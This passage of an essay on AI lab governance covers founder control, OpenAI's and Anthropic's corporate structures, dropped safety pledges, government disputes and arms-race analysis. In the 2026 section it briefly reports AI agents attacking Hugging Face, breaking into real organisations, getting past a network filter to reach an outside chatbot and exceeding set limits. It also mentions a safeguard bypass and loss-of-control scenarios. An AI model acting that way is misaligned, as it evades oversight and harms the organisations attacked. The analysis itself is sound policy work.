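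A well-meaning founder would hope for this result, since power seems to have made the better people behave better. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) is less reassuring. Its experiments used versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the others have to accept the decision. Leaders could choose divisions that raised their own pay but left less for the group as a whole.

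In their first study, with 478 participants, the researchers varied how many followers and how many options leaders had. Having more of either made leaders more corrupt. In a second study, with 240 participants, leaders made such decisions repeatedly. Those who scored higher on honesty in a personality test were less corrupt at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone.

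The two papers do not directly conflict. DeCelles and her colleagues asked people to remember having power and then observed a single decision, while the leaders in the second paper had real power over other people's pay and used it repeatedly. The repeated game is closer to running a company, but still not very close, because the players risked small sums for about an hour and had no board, journalists or reputation to consider. Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing many experiments that use a short writing task to put people in a certain frame of mind. Founders also don't get their power at random, and they may want it more than most people do or care more about the mission. The experiments give some reason to doubt that good character at the start will last, but they don't show how likely a particular founder is to change.

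### DeepMind's bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly got Google to agree not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the names of the board's members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for more autonomy. Olson (2021), in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (*The Wall Street Journal*), reported that they had sought a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 they told their staff that the talks had ended without a deal.

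DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and probably most of the staff. Google also became less interested in letting DeepMind go as the technology became more valuable.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him influence over all of Google's AI but ended what remained of DeepMind's separateness. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis and another executive signed the post explaining the change. He may have concluded that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies needed the technology. He may also have adjusted to his employer's interests over 11 years. Outsiders can't easily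 tell these explanations apart, and Hassabis may not be able to either.

### OpenAI's nonprofit, profit cap and charter

OpenAI tried to avoid having an owner. From March 2019, its nonprofit board controlled the company that raised its money, and the directors owed their first duty to OpenAI's mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

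The cap would have limited investors' returns only if OpenAI made one of the largest fortunes in history. OpenAI also began to loosen the cap well before anyone reached it. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the company had agreed to let it rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have multiplied it by about six within a decade.

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. It would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI has never invoked the clause, even though Anthropic had caught up with it by June 2026 and many people in the industry thought AGI was near.

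OpenAI could argue that Anthropic may not share its values, and that helping one rival would do little to end a race among four or five. But OpenAI judges whether both conditions are met, and a company raising billions of dollars has a strong incentive to decide that no competitor meets them. OpenAI had little to lose when it made the promise in 2018, with hardly any revenue, but it would lose a great deal by keeping it now. In April 2026 Altman published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the emphasis has moved from long-term risk and AGI towards prosperity for all and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies.

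A smaller promise failed sooner. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received it and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

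### How the board dismissed Altman and lost

The nonprofit board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, removed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no details. Toner said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

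Hardly anyone disputed that OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But Brockman resigned the same day, and by 20 November Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. One of them was Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees admired Altman, and most had no idea what he was supposed to have done. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

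Toner reportedly told colleagues that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. In principle she was right, since a charity devoted to humanity should be willing to close a dangerous business. But Microsoft's offer meant that destroying the company would have left the technology largely intact and moved the research to a company with no nonprofit overseeing it. On 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

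WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that a breakdown in trust caused it, not a concern about product safety. It found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The crisis therefore did not directly test whether OpenAI's staff would have supported a board that tried to stop a dangerous model. A board with clear evidence of danger and a better explanation might have kept the support of many employees. Even so, anyone relying on a board to restrain a founder should consider where the staff and computing power would go if the founder were removed.

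### What the restructuring of October 2025 changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. On 28 October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%.

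The profit cap disappeared, and the foundation exchanged its claim on everything above the cap for about a quarter of all payouts. This leaves the foundation better off in ordinary outcomes but worse off if the company pays out enormous sums, which is the case the cap was meant for. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims had totaled $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would now receive $130 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement and would now receive $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the foundation as long as the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. This comparison ignores a warrant that would give the foundation more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold.

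OpenAI's restructuring changed its formal control less than its finances. The attorneys general insisted that the foundation's safety committee keep the power to stop a release, and that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. But nearly the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's, so neither board is likely to overrule the other. The attorneys general are outside the company, don't own its shares and can go to court. That probably makes them a better safeguard than anything OpenAI's founders designed for themselves, although they rarely step in and have many other duties.

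### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI under its nonprofit board and profit cap. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust for their own company, which described it publicly in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects could.

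In practice the trust's majority has been fragile. The trust filled its fourth seat in April 2026, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that he had still not been replaced in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Because Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, the vacancy meant that his side of the board could have outvoted the trust's for about five months.

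Anthropic added a second layer of control before it sold shares to the public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first contained no special share for the founders. A later draft gave 50.1% of the shareholders' vote to a company that the seven co-founders own. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the public filing of 26 October, confirms the figure. Power is now divided among five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail:

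| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders' company | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

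Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 3.2% of the Class A shares, or 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. With the special share, they hold about 61% of the vote together. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares. If they do, they will own less than 5% of Class A and still decide most questions that come to a vote.

Founder control of this kind is less dangerous than what Musk wanted in 2017, because no single founder has it. Any four of the seven can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. But the arrangement has no expiry date, and Bebchuk and Kastiel would have recommended one. It ends only after the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, so if three were left, two of them could control the vote.

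The special share protects Anthropic from its investors, but it doesn't protect the mission from the founders. The trust is meant to do that, but it is unclear whether it could if the founders objected. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the people with these votes may care less about the share price than most employees do.

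If thezvi is right, Anthropic's trust would need the support of either the founders or a good part of the staff to dismiss Amodei. That would make the rules resemble the outcome of November 2023, when staff pressure helped reverse the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman. The requirement has some advantages, since a board of well-meaning outsiders can also be wrong. But it makes the trust a weak check in the case that matters most, when the founders and their colleagues have drifted from the company's mission together.

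The trustees' backgrounds are another reason for doubt. In October 2026 they were the global-health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national-security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had left in 2024. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees would have to recognise from outside that something was going badly wrong, and they have never publicly opposed the company on anything important.

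Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but this status permits its directors to put safety before profit more than it forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the public purpose, so a person the company had endangered could not do so without such a holding.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability before the safeguards for that level were ready. It set out the levels and the safeguards each would require in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023.

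For a while the policy affected what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. But Anthropic both set the security standard and judged whether it had met it, and shortly before the release it narrowed the standard to no longer cover some sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development on its own. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody while competitors were racing ahead. The argument is that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones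 will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The reasoning is reasonable. In Gan's model too, a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a rule that covers everyone. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause only when the lab would lose little by pausing is weak. The condition will also rarely hold, given how short leads have been. Anthropic could have kept more of the original idea by promising to pause whenever its main rivals made the same commitment.

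Keeping the pledge had also become much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.15 billion a quarter in 2025. A pause that cost a tenth of quarterly revenue would have meant losing $115 million then, but $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about fifteen times as much. The embarrassment of breaking a promise does not grow that quickly. Any pledge that relies on reputation alone will therefore tend to weaken as the company grows, and at a frontier lab the danger grows over the same period.

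Critics have repeatedly returned to the change. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from its commitments. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, but also Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, so some had competitive reasons to sign.

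thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and another critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed the dropped pledge beside $500 billion of computing deals, Claude's growing role in AI research and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of his own. Anthropic had supported a California safety law, delayed its Mythos model, blocked biological questions aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China and put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. thezvi accepts that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases.

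Both lists are accurate, though limited. Amodei's is decent evidence that Anthropic still cares about safety and will sometimes make sacrifices for it, but Calvin's shows that the company has kept the freedom to decide case by case how much to sacrifice. A founder who wants outsiders to accept step five needs to give up some of that freedom.

### Why labs stopped work in 2026

The labs did show restraint in 2026 that delayed their own work, mostly after accidents and in some cases months after Anthropic had declared unilateral pauses pointless. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After Anthropic's models broke into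 three real organisations during badly configured tests, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Herbst reports that on 9 October Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

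OpenAI's broadest pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases of agents probing American government websites.

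Written rules played a smaller part. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of danger and the precautions each requires. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level, "Critical", for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The framework slowed some work and changed what customers could do with the model, but it delayed the launch only a little.

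OpenAI gave up more with its decision about the next version. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its set limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI has not pointed to a rule that required this. Its leaders chose to do it because of the test results, in a summer when another public accident would have been very damaging. By the end of October, thezvi was already looking forward to version 6.2.

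Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next main training run is the clearest case of a leader's choice. Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down, and the February revision had removed the rule that might once have required a pause. This counts in his favour because the company was about to sell shares and had good commercial reasons to hurry. The postponement also suggests that Kaplan's argument against stopping alone was too strong, or at least that Anthropic's leaders no longer fully believed it.

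Restraint after accidents is far better than none, and it works well when the accidents are small and come early. Neither lab had a mechanism that reliably stopped work before its agents broke into other people's computers. If the first serious failure of a more powerful system can't be undone, a lab that stops only after failures will stop too late. A fixed rule could in principle make it stop sooner, but a lab that can rewrite its rules may do so just when they start to work against its interests.

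On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus was more guarded. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the rest of the industry did. The founders' share prevents public investors from forcing Amodei either to keep his promise or to break it.

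## Can a private lab keep control once governments want it?

The last stage of Greg Brockman's July 2017 plan for OpenAI was a "government project". OpenAI's founders spent that autumn arguing over which of them would control the company, a question that would matter much less if a government took it over.

A state can take control of a lab through laws, courts and, in the end, police. It has little reason to do this to a company with a slightly better chatbot, but a very strong reason if the company's technology could decide a war. A lab is therefore most likely to lose control in the cases where control matters most.

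This reduces the expected gain from entry. An earlier example put that gain at 0.56 percentage points, assuming that a decisive lead lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten points, an ordinary lead lowers it by one, and one lead in five becomes decisive. If a government takes over three-quarters of the labs with a decisive lead and then does no better than the rival would have done, the gain falls to 0.26 points. A government might do better than that, but the founder's judgement would then have contributed little to the good result.

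When Altman first proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, he said they would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The comparison fits less well than he may have intended, because the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the physicist who had done most to warn the government about the bomb had almost no say in how the government used it.

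### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany in 1933. In London that September he realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, and that a large enough lump of it might explode. He did not know which element would work. He applied for a patent in 1934, but patents normally become public, and he feared what Germany would do with this one. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but in 1936 Szilard kept the patent secret by giving it to the British Admiralty.

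Secrecy became much harder after German chemists discovered nuclear fission in uranium at the end of 1938. Szilard asked other physicists not to publish on whether fission released neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who worked with him in New York, agreed reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and defeated the plan on its own by reporting in April 1939 that each fission released three or four neutrons. Within weeks, scientists in Germany had alerted their government to the possibilities.

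A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

By the summer of 1939, Szilard was no longer only trying to slow the science down. He helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The American effort remained slow until 1941, when a British report showed that a bomb was practical, so the letter may have sped up the work less than its fame suggests.

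The army took over in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, who allowed scientists to know only what their own work required. By then Szilard was in Chicago, helping Fermi build the first reactor. Groves distrusted him and drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to sign it. Agents followed Szilard instead. In 1943 he sold the government his patent rights for about $15,000.

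Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. In 1942 its officials had decided against a full-scale effort, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An Allied intelligence mission found good evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944. The American project, which employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, continued even though the original reason for it had disappeared. Rotblat left, but hardly anyone followed him.

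Szilard tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In May 1945 he visited James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes was more interested in how the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to manage. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where Groves held it up. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

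Szilard had more success after the war. He and other scientists lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put the field under a civilian commission.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Szilard lost control in stages, and he had a good reason for each. First he needed secrecy, then money, and then factories on a scale that only a state could provide. An AI lab also needs things that the state can withhold, such as permission to export its products, electricity for its data centres and protection from foreign spies.

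Fear of a rival plays much the same role in AI as it did in the atomic bomb project. In 1939 Szilard had sound reasons to worry about Germany, which had excellent physicists and had discovered fission. But neither he nor anyone else could stop the American bomb project once that fear proved wrong. AI labs know more about their rivals than he did because they can test the models that Chinese companies release, though they can't test a secret military project.

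The comparison with Szilard fails on ownership. He had a patent for a reaction nobody could yet produce, and he worked in borrowed laboratories. A frontier lab owns its models, employs the people who understand them, and can raise large sums without the state. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and Anthropic raised more than twice that when it listed its shares. Also, only governments buy nuclear bombs, while hundreds of millions of people and many businesses rely on AI models. A government that seized a lab and drove away its staff could badly damage its own economy.

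A government that needed the bomb in 1943 had to keep its physicists working, whereas a government that needs AI today can choose among several labs. But a lab has a kind of power that Szilard never had, because it can train a model to refuse some requests, and the refusals go with the model to whoever buys it.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Claude was soon running on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

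The two sides then disagreed over the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company drop these exceptions, and Anthropic refused.

Hegseth's position is stronger than it may look, because voters choose the government, not Anthropic, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier for permission. Amodei replied that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a person involved, and that the law has not kept up with surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If Amodei is right, "all lawful purposes" includes uses that Congress has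 never seriously considered.

Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply what he wanted. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. On 3 March Hegseth carried out the first threat, using two separate laws to bar Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government normally reserves the label for companies with links to foreign adversaries.

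Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The larger threat was that thousands of other Pentagon contractors might drop Claude to protect their own contracts. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, though no court has tested the figure. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. That suggests the military did not find the model especially unreliable, or at least had nothing as good to replace it.

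### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions create a "supply chain risk" | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
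| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company, in breach of the company's right to free speech. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The judges in Washington held that the law before them was broader than hers, but did not say she had misread hers, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. They also excused the Pentagon for skipping the procedure the law requires before an exclusion, because they found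 the error had done no harm. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the one Lin applied, required malice.

The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could send updates. Much safety research aims to let labs shape what their models will and won't do, and under this reasoning that ability can become a legal ground for excluding a lab.

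The law firm also notes that the government only had to win once. Lin's injunction prevents the Pentagon from using the first law, but the second law is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor.

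*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. A think tank allied with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Whatever the legal merit of that argument, a safety-minded founder who argues convincingly that the technology is dangerous also gives the state a stronger reason to take charge of it.

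On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On the same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, categories much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic had asked for. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war.

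### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had still ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

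OpenAI's limits work differently from Anthropic's. The contract refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and OpenAI said those versions would continue to apply even if the government later changed them. OpenAI also supplies the models through the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff, so it has some chance of noticing misuse. But the contract forbids a model to direct weapons independently only where law or policy requires human control.

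After several days of criticism, Altman said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then got the Pentagon to add an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. A lab on good terms with a government can evidently get something close to one of the limits Anthropic wanted. But the government's lawyers will usually decide what counts as lawful or deliberate. A company that objects can do little except cancel the contract and risk the treatment Anthropic got.

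Anthropic tried to keep control over two uses of its model, and it succeeded in the narrow sense that the Pentagon says it no longer uses Claude for war. It did not affect whether the military uses AI in these ways, since other suppliers can step in. OpenAI settled for influence rather than control and kept the Pentagon as a customer. Its willingness to sign also made Anthropic's refusal much less of a problem for the Pentagon. If every frontier lab had insisted on the same two exceptions, Hegseth could hardly have excluded them all.

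### The June export order

A government can refuse to buy from a lab, as the dispute over military use showed, but it can also stop the lab from selling. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

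The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models. The government lifted the export order on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

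This was a far more powerful measure than the Pentagon's label. One private letter, which no court had reviewed, took a company's best products off the market worldwide within hours. It is also harder to call this measure simply an abuse. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models* notes that two days earlier Anthropic had asked for the government to have power to block models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic complained that this order did not follow fair and fact-based rules. A lab that wants binding regulation has to accept that officials will sometimes use their powers badly, though the lab can reasonably ask for written reasons and a right of appeal.

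Neither episode amounts to a takeover. Anthropic still owns its models, chooses what to train and sells to almost everyone except the Pentagon. But in 2026 nobody had shown that AI could decide a war between great powers. If officials came to believe it could, a lab would probably face more serious measures than a supply-chain label.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would follow if states did believe this. It accepts the assumptions behind the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China, and concludes that those assumptions make the race self-defeating. The models of racing between labs leave out war and a government's power over its own citizens, both of which matter here.

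The case for racing, as they present it, needs two assumptions:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about their own survival.

The advantage in the first assumption has to come suddenly. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, or could see the result coming and interfere. The advantage also has to overcome nuclear weapons, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities still has a means of defence.

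The first danger is war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, a rational Chinese government would see it as a threat to its survival. It might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps through hacking, was less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and giant data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the work would keep China from catching up that way, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

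A state that got through this stage could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely that is, but they argue that the first assumption makes it both more likely and more damaging. A sudden leap in ability leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a system that could defeat every army in the world would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of.

The last danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could overpower China could also overpower Congress and the courts. Many supporters of an American project want it in order to defend democracy, but its staff would have to build it quickly, in secret and without public input. If a state had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of avoiding each of these three dangers, its chance of avoiding all three would be 51%.

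Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, as in Grace's game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

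The result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to think the other at least 50% likely to hold back. Another of their examples shows how a rational state might still build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead, accepting a 10% risk to all of humanity. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10% to change their minds.

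Verification is probably the weakest part of the paper. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be an exception, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and ordinary business would not yet depend on it. But companies now train their most powerful commercial models in the same kind of data centre, and satellite images can't show whether the next model trained there will be able to help with accounts or defeat an army. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far fewer chips.

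The paper suggests that founders who expect the first superintelligence to be decisive should also expect foreign spies, possible sabotage and a government that wants to take charge. If they do not expect it to be decisive, they have less to fear from the state, but also less reason to insist on being first.

### The case for a democratic lead

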